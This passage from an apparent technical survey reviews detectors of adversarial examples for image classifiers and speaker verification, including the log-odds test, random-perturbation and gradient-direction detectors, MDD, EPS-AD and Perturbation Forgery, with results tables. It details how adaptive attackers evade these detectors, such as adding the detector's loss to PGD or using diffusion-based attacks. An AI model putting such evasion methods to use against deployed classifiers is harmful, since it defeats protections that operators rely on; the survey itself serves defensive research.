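$$\max_{z\neq y}\big\{\bar g_{y,z}(x)-\tau_{y,z}\big\}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives an image a logit of 6.0 for "truck" and 4.0 for "cat", so the log-odds of cat against truck are −2.0. Over a few hundred noisy copies of the image, the log-odds average −0.5, a change of 1.5. On clean truck images, noise changes the log-odds of this pair by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardised change is therefore $(1.5-0.1)/0.4=3.5$, which exceeds the pair's threshold of 2.5, so the test flags the image.

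The average log-odds are still negative after the noise, so the classifier still prefers "truck". Roth and colleagues also found in their experiments that noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other alternative, but never made it the most probable class. Adding noise and checking the new label would therefore miss most attacks that the log-odds test catches.

A table of the normal distribution would give the wrong probability for the value 3.5, although it looks like an ordinary z-score. The 1.5 is an average over hundreds of noisy copies, so it fluctuates less than the single copies that the standard deviation describes. The test also takes the maximum over all alternative classes, nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, and each adds a chance of a false alarm.

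The thresholds have to come from data. Roth and colleagues chose them on held-out images to catch as many adversarial examples as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below 1%. They describe the test as "completely attack agnostic". This is true of the statistic but not quite of the thresholds, because the held-out images included adversarial examples.

The detector used noise from three families (uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli) at several strengths. It made 256 noisy copies of the image for each combination of family and strength, then decided whether to flag the image by a vote across the combinations. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of copies. A single well-chosen combination with fewer copies was about ten times faster and lost little accuracy.

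#### Correcting the label

The standardised changes also give an estimate of the correct label. The simple rule picks the class whose standardised change exceeds its threshold by the most. It counts the predicted class's excess as zero, so it keeps the prediction when no alternative reaches its threshold. In the example, "cat" exceeds its threshold by 1.0. If "dog" has a standardised change of 1.2 and a threshold of 2.0, it falls short by 0.8, and the rule corrects "truck" to "cat".

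Roth and colleagues obtained higher accuracy by training a separate logistic regression for each predicted class on the standardised changes. This version needs adversarial examples for training, and they used PGD examples. The accuracy figures in the table come from this version and are all for CIFAR-10. The noise-averaged attack in the last two rows is their adaptive attack, a form of EOT with 100 noisy copies at every step.

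| Network and attack | False alarms | Detection rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, PGD | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Seven-layer network, PGD | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 89.5% |
| Seven-layer network, PGD with a Euclidean budget | 1.0% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Seven-layer network, C&W | 4.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
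| Seven-layer network, noise-averaged PGD | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| Wide residual network, noise-averaged PGD | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |

On ImageNet, the test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of ordinary PGD examples on five networks, with false-alarm rates from 0.3% to 1.9%.

Against the adaptive attack, the detection rate on the wide network fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, even though Roth and colleagues had raised the false-alarm limit from 1% to 5%. In the invented labelling service, the detector would then catch 714 of the 1,000 altered images and wrongly flag 405 of the 9,000 clean ones (4.5%).

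Under the adaptive attack, the log-odds test's corrected accuracy on the wide network is 56.0%, almost the same as the 55.2% that an adversarially trained wide network reached under PGD. Roth and colleagues concluded that adversarial training compares badly because they compared the 55.2% with their own 92.7%, which was measured against an attacker who ignores the detector. PGD on an adversarially trained network attacks the entire defence. The log-odds test is still more accurate on clean images, where the adversarially trained network scored 87.3%, and on the two smaller networks it also leads by 12 to 16 points on attacked images.

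The later adaptive attack on the log-odds test showed that a metric justified by its results on the attacks its designers tried may offer little protection once an attacker optimises against it. *Beware the Black-Box* reports that the researchers who broke the test blamed the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

#### What the propositions prove

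The abstract of the 2019 paper promises conditions that guarantee detection. The body has three propositions, all about how an attack moves the features:

- An attacker who could edit the features directly would do best to move them along the difference between the weight vectors of the target class and the true class. This holds for limits with a suitable geometric shape.
- Any change of features that turns the true label into a wrong one has a non-negative component along the corresponding difference of weight vectors.
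- A small enough gradient-like step on the pixels brings the features closer to where the attacker wants them, provided that the step points roughly the right way to begin with.

These results help explain why gradient attacks move the features in a predictable direction. Detection also requires that noise move them back, which Roth and colleagues conjecture and support with experiments. If noise does undo part of the alteration, the log-odds shift towards the true class, and the test can measure that shift. But this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, and no proposition shows that the shift is large enough to reach the threshold.

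### Fifty noisy copies or one

A defender who can't obtain the scores for all classes can still measure the score for the predicted one. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise to an image $m$ times, typically with $m=50$, and record the relative drop in the score of the predicted class $c$:

$$r=\frac{F(x)_c-F(x+\eta)_c}{F(x)_c}.$$

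The method summarises the $m$ drops by 17 quantiles, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile in steps of five points. A support vector machine trained on clean and adversarial images then uses these quantiles to classify the input as clean or adversarial. Because it learns the pattern from examples, it doesn't have to assume that adversarial scores drop more. But it can't correct the label, because the drops contain no information about the other classes.

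Huang and colleagues justify the method with a geometric argument. Suppose that the boundary between the true and the wrong class is flat, perpendicular to the alteration $\delta$, and passes through the clean image. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, its component along $\delta$ is normal with the same standard deviation. The probability that at least one of $m$ noisy copies crosses back is

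$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)^{m}.$$

A perpendicular boundary is the worst case because a tilted one would be closer to the adversarial example. With $m=50$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the chance of at least one crossing is above 63% when $\|\delta\|$ is below about 0.10. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, detection held until $\|\delta\|$ reached roughly that length and then declined, which they take as confirmation.

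The agreement is less impressive than it looks. One crossing in 50 copies affects 2% of the drops, so it won't affect a detector that discards everything above the 90% quantile. About five copies would have to cross, which by the formula requires $\|\delta\|$ below 0.064. The detector probably works at 0.10 because the score starts to fall well before a copy reaches the boundary, which the argument doesn't model.

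At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 98.7% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10 when the classifier had been retrained with noisy images, and 77.1% when it had not. The retraining lowered normal accuracy by one to three points. Some of the attacks were very weak. The FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 had a perturbation budget of 0.001, which is about a thirtieth of 8/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual.

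Huang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. When they tuned C&W to produce examples that the classifier labelled with 97% confidence, detection fell to 83.7% for a detector trained on another attack. When they added the detector's loss to the attack on MNIST, detection remained at 95.6%. The second result is weak evidence of robustness because the attack's gradient estimate was unreliable. The attack estimated the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and recomputing the detector's loss, but the loss varied with each noise draw even when no pixel changed. An attack with a better gradient estimate might be much more effective.

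The gradient-direction detector needs only one random perturbation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, start from the observation that an attack on a clean image pushes its features in much the same direction before and after a little noise, while the direction changes considerably for an adversarial example. For each query image the detector

1. makes one randomly perturbed copy and retrieves the most similar clean image of the predicted class from a reference set;
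2. takes a small FGSM step on all three images for each of the four most probable classes, and records the direction in which the features move;
3. computes the angular similarity between each pair of directions, which gives three numbers per class;
4. passes these numbers to a random forest (a vote among decision trees, 30 in this case), which Wu and colleagues train on clean and adversarial images.

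The retrieved image is useful because a single random perturbation can give a misleading result by chance. Nearby clean images of the same class should respond to an attack in similar ways, but an adversarial example really belongs to another class, so its response should differ.

Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that adds noise once and measures how far the features move. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, its AUC was between 50.0% and 69.3% for the five attacks, while the gradient-direction detector scored at least 99.7%. The direction of the response therefore seems much more informative than its size, at least with only one noisy copy. Training the gradient-direction detector only on FGSM examples gave nearly the same results for this network, but with a DenseNet classifier its AUC against C&W was 83.7%.

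One perturbation takes more than one pass through the network. Three gradient steps for each of four classes require twelve gradient computations, and measuring the features takes additional passes. The total is still far below the hundreds of copies in the full log-odds test.

The detector lost most of its advantage against an attacker who knew the detector. Wu and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with an objective that combined the classifier's loss with all the similarity scores. The AUC fell to 62.5%–64.1% (guessing gives 50%), although 53.5%–60.3% of the attacks still fooled the classifier. Wu and colleagues call the detector's white-box performance state of the art, but in that experiment they compared it with the simple one-perturbation detector, which scored 53%.

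### The score before and after cleaning

Cleaning is more targeted than adding noise because it tries to remove only the adversarial alteration. If a network can do this, the protected model's output should change a lot for adversarial examples and hardly at all for clean inputs. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to protect speaker verification, in which a system compares a new recording with an enrolled one and accepts the speaker if the similarity score is high enough. An attacker alters an impostor's recording to raise the score.

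The Mask Diffusion Detector (MDD) converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. It hides random patches, adds noise, and has a diffusion model reconstruct the clean spectrogram with the help of a transcript. After another network has turned the result back into sound, the verification system scores both versions. With $s$ for the original score and $s'$ for the score after cleaning, the detector flags the recording if

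$$d=|s-s'|>\tau .$$

The threshold is the smallest $\tau$ that keeps the share of clean recordings scoring above it within the chosen false-alarm rate. With 1,000 clean recordings and a rate of 5%, at most 50 may score above it. Bai and colleagues need no adversarial examples to set the threshold or train the diffusion model, whereas the log-odds test, the random-perturbation detector and the gradient-direction detector all relied on some.

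The test used 1,000 clean recordings and 1,000 PGD examples. With 10% of the spectrogram hidden, the detector caught 98.0% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 96.9% at 5%. An earlier diffusion-based cleaner caught 78.0% and 71.7% at the same false-alarm rates, even though its training included adversarial examples.

Hiding more of the spectrogram made detection worse. With everything hidden, the verification system could no longer tell speakers apart using the cleaned recordings, but the detector still caught 47.6% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is probably because PGD had raised the original scores so much that they were far from almost any $s'$. Before cleaning, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often) was 73.2% under attack. A rate above 50% means that the altered impostors tended to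 score higher than the genuine speakers. An attacker who stopped as soon as the system accepted the impostor would be harder to catch this way.

The cleaned recordings are less reliable than the detector. Cleaning reduced the equal error rate under attack from 73.2% to 18.0%, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.0% on unattacked recordings. An operator would therefore do better to flag suspicious recordings than to replace every recording with its cleaned version.

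Bai and colleagues tested the method only against PGD attacks on the verification system, though they claim that it generalises across attack types. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies the same score difference to several cleaners, again with thresholds from clean recordings only, and reports that it works well for most of them. It also includes an adaptive attack on the cleaner and the verification system together. Against the weakest cleaner, the attack produced an equal error rate of 53.3%. The error rate was only 1.2% when the system scored the same recordings without cleaning, so the attack raised the score after cleaning and left the original score low. Because MDD uses the absolute difference, it would flag a large rise as readily as a large drop. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to raise both scores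 together to keep the difference small.

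## Expected perturbation score: many noisy copies of one image

MDD runs a diffusion model to the end to produce a cleaned recording, which it compares with the original. At every step, this kind of model also estimates how the input would have to change to look more like the training data. A detector can use this estimate directly, without finishing the cleaning or using the classifier under attack.

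### The score and its norm

Let $p$ be the probability density of clean images. The score of an image $x$ is the gradient of the log-density,

$$\nabla_x \log p(x),$$

a vector with one entry per pixel value that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. (It has nothing to do with the scores a classifier gives to its labels.) Its length is the score norm. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ the score is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is zero at the mean and grows with distance from it. A large score norm therefore suggests that an image lies away from where clean images are common.

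Nobody can write down $p$ for photographs, but a network can learn the score without it. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, do this by denoising score matching. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$, which gives $\tilde x$, and train a network $s$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\,\big\|\tilde x+\sigma^2 s(\tilde x)-x\big\|^2 .$$

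This is small when $\tilde x+\sigma^2 s(\tilde x)$ is close to the original image, so the network learns to denoise. Its output is the correction to each pixel divided by $\sigma^2$. For example, if a noisy pixel has the value 0.50, the network estimates that the original was 0.48, and $\sigma=0.1$, then the score for that pixel is $(0.48-0.50)/0.1^2=-2$. The network learns the score for noisy images, not clean ones, so a diffusion model has a separate estimate for each noise level.

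Yoon and colleagues designed their defence to clean images rather than to detect attacks. It adds enough noise to drown out an adversarial alteration, then follows the score back towards plausible images. The noise also damages clean images, and accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.80% to 86.14%. They therefore added a check that treats an image as natural if its score norm is below a threshold and uses a different noise setting for it. With the check, clean accuracy rose to 95.74%, while accuracy under an adaptive attack fell only slightly, from 70.01% to 69.85%.

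The score norm separated natural from attacked images for most of the attacks Yoon and colleagues tried. The exceptions were their "joint" attacks, which combine the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the defence would move the image. An attacker who has the score network can lower the norm while fooling the classifier.

### Why one score is a poor signal

Even without such an attacker, the norm depends heavily on the noise level at which the defender queries the network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, measured score norms for 200 natural and adversarial ImageNet images. Most natural images had lower norms than adversarial ones at the same noise level, but the two groups overlapped considerably at every level.

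On ImageNet, the single score norm detected a Euclidean version of FGSM with an AUC of 47.9% at noise level 1, 88.3% at level 20 and 59.6% at level 100, where levels run to 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the best level was 5. A level that works well against one attack can also work poorly against another. At level 20 on ImageNet, the norm had an AUC of 98.3% against ordinary FGSM but only 72.1% against the basic iterative method (BIM), which is roughly PGD without the random start.

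### From an image to a vector

The expected perturbation score (EPS) averages over noise levels instead of choosing one:

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,T)}\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of clean images after the diffusion process has added noise up to level $t$. Zhang and colleagues set $T=20$ for CIFAR-10 and $T=50$ for ImageNet, so they use only the lightest 2% and 5% of the noise scale. To compute $S(x)$, the detector

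1. makes one noisy copy for each level $t$ from 1 to $T$, by shrinking the pixel values slightly and adding Gaussian noise: $x_t=\gamma_t x+\sigma_t z$;
2. passes each copy, together with its level, through a pre-trained diffusion model, which returns an estimated score of the same size as the image;
3. averages the $T$ estimates.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the result is a vector of 3,072 numbers. The detector never runs the diffusion model backwards, so it produces no cleaned image.

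Zhang and colleagues use the norm of this vector alone as a detector, which they call EPS-N. Their main method, EPS-AD, also keeps the direction and compares the vector with the EPS vectors of a set of clean images.

### MMD with a single test image

EPS-AD makes the comparison with the MMD. The unbiased estimate divides by $m(m-1)$, which is zero when there is only one query, so EPS-AD uses the biased version, which includes each input's similarity to itself. With clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a test image $y$,

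$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k\big(S(x_i),S(x_j)\big)-\frac{2}{n}\sum_i k\big(S(x_i),S(y)\big)+k\big(S(y),S(y)\big).$$

The first term depends only on the reference set, and the last is 1 for a Gaussian kernel and for the deep kernel that EPS-AD uses, so only the middle term varies between test images. Suppose the first term is 0.60. A clean test image with an average similarity of 0.55 to the reference set gets $0.60-1.10+1=0.50$, and an adversarial one with an average similarity of 0.10 gets 1.40.

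When applied to one image, this MMD loses most of what made it a distance between distributions. Ranking images by it is the same as ranking them by their average similarity to clean images, which is a kernel density estimate. The older kernel density detector computes the same kind of quantity on the classifier's last hidden layer, while EPS-AD uses different features and a different kernel.

Zhang and colleagues trained the kernel on the EPS vectors of 10,000 clean images, 10,000 FGSM examples and 10,000 Euclidean FGSM examples, with a budget of 1/255 for both attacks. They describe the method as modelling the distribution of natural data. That is true of the diffusion model, but the kernel was also trained on adversarial examples, which matters when interpreting the results.

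### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that EPS separates clean from adversarial images in a simplified world. They assume that clean images follow a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every pixel value and no correlation between pixels, that the added noise is Gaussian, and that an adversarial example is a clean image plus an alteration $\varepsilon$. Then clean images have EPS vectors distributed as $N(0,\sigma_S^2 I)$, and adversarial examples have EPS vectors distributed as $N(-\mu_S,\sigma_S^2 I)$, with

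$$\mu_S=\mathbb{E}_t\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2},\qquad \sigma_S^2=\mathbb{E}_t\,\frac{1}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2}.$$

The alteration shifts the average vector but does not change the spread. It follows that, with a Gaussian kernel, a larger shift makes an adversarial example less likely to closely resemble a clean image, so its MMD tends to be higher.

Real photographs are far from satisfying this assumption, which Zhang and colleagues present as a common simplification, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Two other limits seem more important, namely that the theorem does not involve the classifier and that the size of the shift depends only on the size of $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same length would shift the vector just as far, so the result applies to altered images in general, including harmlessly altered ones.

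The theorem also doesn't explain why averaging over noise levels helps, so the case for it is empirical. In the formulas, more noise shrinks the shift faster than the spread, so the lightest noise should separate the groups best. But EPS-AD with only the lightest level was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 51.7% on CIFAR-10 and 51.1% on ImageNet. The formula for $\sigma_S^2$ also doesn't account for independent noise cancelling out, because it averages the variances at the separate levels.

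### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments cover twelve attacks, including FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Iterative attacks ran for only five steps. Each AUC comes from 500 clean and 500 adversarial images. The older baselines are kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and LiBRe, a detector based on a Bayesian neural network.

On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, EPS-AD had an AUC of at least 99.9% against every attack. The single score norm had at least 96.7%, so this dataset is a poor test of how much averaging helps. The methods differ much more on ImageNet. The table uses a budget of 4/255 except where stated, and its last column is for examples made on a ResNet-101, while the older detectors were built for a ResNet-50.

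| Detector (AUC, ImageNet) | PGD | Euclidean BIM | AutoAttack | PGD at 1/255 | PGD from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 97.2% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 60.0% |
| LID | 97.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.7% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| LiBRe | 95.3% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.4% | 84.1% |
| Single score norm | 89.7% | 67.6% | 91.5% | 53.5% | 89.7% |
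| EPS-N | 99.8% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 61.5% | 99.8% |
| EPS-AD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

EPS-AD's results are most impressive in the 1/255 column, where it stayed above 95% on all twelve attacks and none of the four older detectors exceeded 88% on any of them. The last column shows that detectors built on a classifier's features have trouble with examples aimed at a different classifier. EPS-AD avoids this problem because it doesn't use a classifier.

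EPS-N does badly against Euclidean BIM, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the norm discarding direction. That is plausible, but EPS-N also lacks a trained kernel, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Training the kernel on raw pixels without EPS gave only about 71%, so the kernel alone can't explain the full method's performance.

The method works nearly as well without the noisy copies. When Zhang and colleagues queried the diffusion model at all the noise levels but added no noise to the image, the AUC at 1/255 on ImageNet was between 92.6% and 99.6%. Adding noise raised the AUC by 1.9 points on average and by 4.8 at most.

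EPS detected CIFAR-10 attacks at 2/255 about as well with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as with one trained on CIFAR-10, with AUCs from 96.6% to 99.9%. This suggests that EPS responds more to fine-grained irregularities that look much the same in any photograph than to what the photograph shows.

### Noise levels and computing time

Each noise level costs one pass through the diffusion model, so $T$ is also the number of passes per image. (The defender computes the vectors for the reference set only once.) These are the figures for Euclidean FGSM, timed on one RTX 3090 graphics card:

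| Levels averaged | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, seconds per image | ImageNet, AUC | ImageNet, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.94% | 0.021 | 56.62% | 0.268 |
| 10 | 95.66% | 0.028 | 69.12% | 0.498 |
| 20 | 99.95% | 0.043 | 99.17% | 0.992 |
| 50 | 99.88% | 0.090 | 100% | 2.369 |
| 100 | 99.85% | 0.168 | 99.30% | 4.696 |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method is insensitive to the number of levels holds only for 20 or more. On CIFAR-10, averaging over all 1,000 levels still gave 98.70%.

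On small images, EPS-AD takes about as long as the older detectors, of which Mahalanobis distance took 0.029 seconds on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance took 0.069 seconds per image, and EPS-AD with 50 levels took 34 times as long. At that speed, one card would need about six and a half hours to check the 10,000 images that the invented labelling service receives each day. Shrinking the images to 128 by 128 pixels cut the time to 0.780 seconds and left the AUC at 99.91%. Later researchers who tested EPS-AD on 100 ImageNet classes used only 1,000 images per attack because computing EPS took so long.

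### No threshold, and a thin test against informed attackers

Zhang and colleagues report only AUCs. They give no threshold and no rule for setting one to achieve a given false-alarm rate. This doesn't matter when the AUC is 100%, because some threshold then separates clean and adversarial images perfectly, but it does matter at 96.4%, the AUC for PGD at 1/255. If the statistic were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that AUC would mean detecting about 81% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 58% at 1%.

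A permutation test can keep the false-alarm rate for a single test image at or below 5%. Given $n$ reference images, it compares each of the $n+1$ images with the other $n$ and flags the test image only if its MMD ranks in the top 5% of the $n+1$ values. This requires at least 19 reference images, none of them used to train the kernel.

Attackers who know about the detector are harder to defend against. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an objective that rewarded a high classifier loss and penalised the detector's MMD with weight $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the AUC fell from 100% to 91.5%, and the attack's success rate against the classifier fell from 96% to 4%. They conclude that evading the detector makes it hard to fool the classifier. But an attacker would choose a weight in between, and they report success rates only for $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=10^{-5}$,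 the AUC was already down to 93.5%. A defender needs to know what share of images both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The AUC doesn't measure this because it covers all attacked images, including those that failed to fool the classifier.

None of the twelve attacks used a diffusion model, either. Diff-PGD uses one to guide its changes to the image, and DiffAttack makes its changes in a diffusion model's internal representation of the image. Both aim for natural-looking results, which a density-based detector has trouble rejecting. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks on DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 66.7% under AutoAttack, 55.0% under Diff-PGD and 47.2% under DiffAttack. EPS-AD relies on the same kind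 of model, so these attacks would probably weaken it too, though we can't infer by how much from accuracy after cleaning. The joint attacks on the plain score norm also suggest that EPS-AD could be weakened.

### Using the score norm to decide how much to clean

A defender can also use EPS when cleaning images instead of flagging them. DiffPure adds noise up to a fixed level $t^*$, which is 100 for CIFAR-10, and then runs the diffusion model backwards to recover a clean image. Too little noise leaves part of the alteration in place, and too much destroys the image's content. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a picture of a dog was classified as "frog" after cleaning with noise up to level 100, but as "dog" after cleaning with noise up to level 60.

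Their method, Sample-Specific Noise Injection, sets the level separately for each image. (DDAD, by contrast, decides for a whole batch whether to clean it.) Sun and colleagues found that score norms rise steadily with the perturbation budget, so they use the norm of EPS to estimate how much cleaning an image needs. The main version of the rule is

$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\|S(x)\|-\mu)/\tau\big)},$$

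where $\mu$ is the average EPS norm of 5,000 clean images, $\tau=20$ controls how sharply the level changes, and $b$ lets the level exceed $t^*$ for the most suspicious images. With $t^*=100$ and $b=0$, an image with an average norm gets level 50, one whose norm is 40 higher gets level 88, and one whose norm is 40 lower gets level 12. A second version makes the level a linear function of the norm. There is no detection threshold, so a clean image with a high norm gets more noise than it needs, but the defence doesn't reject it.

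Sun and colleagues added the rule to the purifiers DiffPure, GDMP and GNS. On CIFAR-10, GDMP and GNS clean images in several rounds. The researchers attacked the whole defence, including the rule, using PGD and EOT with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Purifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed level | Clean accuracy, level set per image | Attacked accuracy, fixed level | Attacked accuracy, level set per image |
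|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% | 48.63% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% | 40.95% |
| GNS, CIFAR-10 | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% | 56.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.23% | 70.25% | 30.34% | 33.66% |
| GDMP, ImageNet | 74.22% | 75.07% | 0.39% | 5.21% |
| GNS, ImageNet | 70.18% | 72.69% | 42.45% | 43.48% |

The gains on clean images are consistent. Several gains on attacked images are too small to mean much. The test set had 512 images, so DiffPure's 0.65-point gain on CIFAR-10 amounts to about three images. Under another adaptive attack, GNS lost 1.1 points. Replacing EPS with a single score norm still improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack, which independently supports averaging over noise levels.

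Sun and colleagues' method increases DiffPure's time per image modestly on CIFAR-10, from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on an A100, but by 61% on ImageNet, from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, although they call the overhead minimal. Yoon and colleagues had already switched between noise settings according to each image's score norm four years earlier, although Sun and colleagues describe their own work as the first attempt to adjust the noise for each image. The newer rule replaces that switch with a continuous scale.

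## Two fast single-image detectors: forged perturbations and gradient energy

EPS-AD takes seconds per image on large photographs because it runs a diffusion model once for every noise level. Two newer detectors also examine one image at a time, but each runs a single computation on the pixels alone, without querying the classifier under attack. Perturbation Forgery is a neural network trained to recognise artificial attack noise. The mimetic detector is a formula that measures how rough an image is.

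### Are the noises of different attacks alike?

A detector trained on one attack often misses others, as the outlier class trained on FGSM did. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by modelling the noise (the difference between an adversarial image and its original). They claim that the noise distributions of different attacks lie close together. If so, a defender could randomly vary the noise of one well-known attack many times and train a detector on the results, because the varied distributions would surround those of attacks the defender has never seen.

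Closeness here means a small Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The proof is in the supplement to the conference version, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025). It compares the noise of two attacks, $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, with $P$, a "noise" that is always zero. Neither attack may alter an image by more than $\epsilon$, so

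$$W_1(Q_i,Q_j)\;\le\;W_1(Q_i,P)+W_1(P,Q_j)\;\le\;2\epsilon .$$

This is true, but it holds for any alteration of limited size, including camera noise and compression. It also holds for clean images, because $P$ is the noise of an unaltered image. The bound puts $P$ within $\epsilon$ of every attack, while two attacks can be $2\epsilon$ apart, so closeness can't explain how a detector would tell attacks from clean images. Wang and colleagues then deduce that the attack distributions have an "open covering", but every set in a metric space has one. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on samples from the covering will recognise new attacks.

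The method also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. FGSM noise doesn't, because the attack moves nearly every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. A normal distribution can still match the average noise and the correlations between pixels, which largely determine the noise's texture, and this may be enough for the method to work. When Wang and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one that describes only the direction of the noise vector, the AUC on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.24 points.

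### Forging the training data

The defender

1. runs FGSM on clean training images and subtracts the originals, which gives a collection of noise images (1,000 per dataset in the experiments);
2. estimates their mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$;
3. shifts both at random for each training batch $i$, with $\hat\mu_i=\hat\mu+\alpha_i m_i$ and $\hat\Sigma_i=\hat\Sigma+\beta_i V_i$, where $m_i$ and $V_i$ are a random vector and a random matrix, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are random scales;
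4. samples noise from the shifted distribution for half the images in the batch;
5. erases the noise everywhere except on sharp edges within the important parts of the picture;
6. adds what remains to the images, labels them "adversarial", labels the other half of the batch "clean", and trains an ordinary two-class network on the batch.

For step 5, an edge filter (the Sobel operator) finds the sharp edges, and two other networks find the important parts. One network marks the objects that stand out, and the other marks the regions that most influence a classifier's decision. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, the noise might remain along the dog's outline and in its fur, but not in the sky.

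The forged images don't have to fool any classifier, so the network learns to recognise a texture whether or not it does any harm. The other half of each batch contains only clean images, so the network isn't trained to accept harmless noise. The LID detector's training set, by contrast, included randomly noisy images labelled as harmless.

### Results on attacks absent from training

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its AUC was between 98.6% and 99.4% against eight attacks that they had not used in training. Five of the eight are iterated versions of FGSM, so their noise unsurprisingly resembles FGSM noise. EPS-AD did better on six of the eight attacks, by up to 0.9 points.

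Perturbation Forgery is much faster than EPS-AD, however. It took 4.85 seconds to check 100 images, while EPS-AD took 396.81 and LID took 1.80. At that rate, it could check the invented labelling service's 10,000 daily images in about eight minutes, compared with about 11 hours for EPS-AD.

The harder test used attacks that rely on generative models. CDA, TTP and M3D use generative adversarial networks, while DiffAttack and Diff-PGD use diffusion models. The comparison includes SPAD, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers that also trains on artificial noise, and DIRE, which detects images made by diffusion models.

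| Detector (AUC, ImageNet100) | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | 96.7% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 47.0% | 15.1% |
| SPAD | 93.9% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| DIRE | 89.8% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Perturbation Forgery | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Perturbation Forgery without the edge filter | 98.7% | 72.4% | 69.8% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

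The first row confirms that diffusion-based attacks weaken EPS-AD, as suspected. An AUC of 15.1% means EPS-AD rated a clean photograph as more suspicious than a Diff-PGD example about 85% of the time.

The last row suggests that the method generalizes to these attacks because of the edge filter, not because it covers noise distributions. CDA is the exception because its noise covers more of the image. Wang and colleagues added the mask because they knew that generative attacks concentrate their noise in detailed and prominent areas. The detector's design therefore used prior knowledge of these attacks, even though the network was not trained on examples of them.

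On CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught between 97.6% and 98.7% of the examples from nine attacks. It also worked on photographs of faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks, with an AUC of 99.99% for each.

The detector was less reliable when the attack's perturbation was smaller than the noise used in training. With training noise at 4/255, the AUC against PGD at 2/255 was 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 95.1% on ImageNet100. Training with noise at both 2/255 and 4/255 raised the AUC to about 99% on both datasets.

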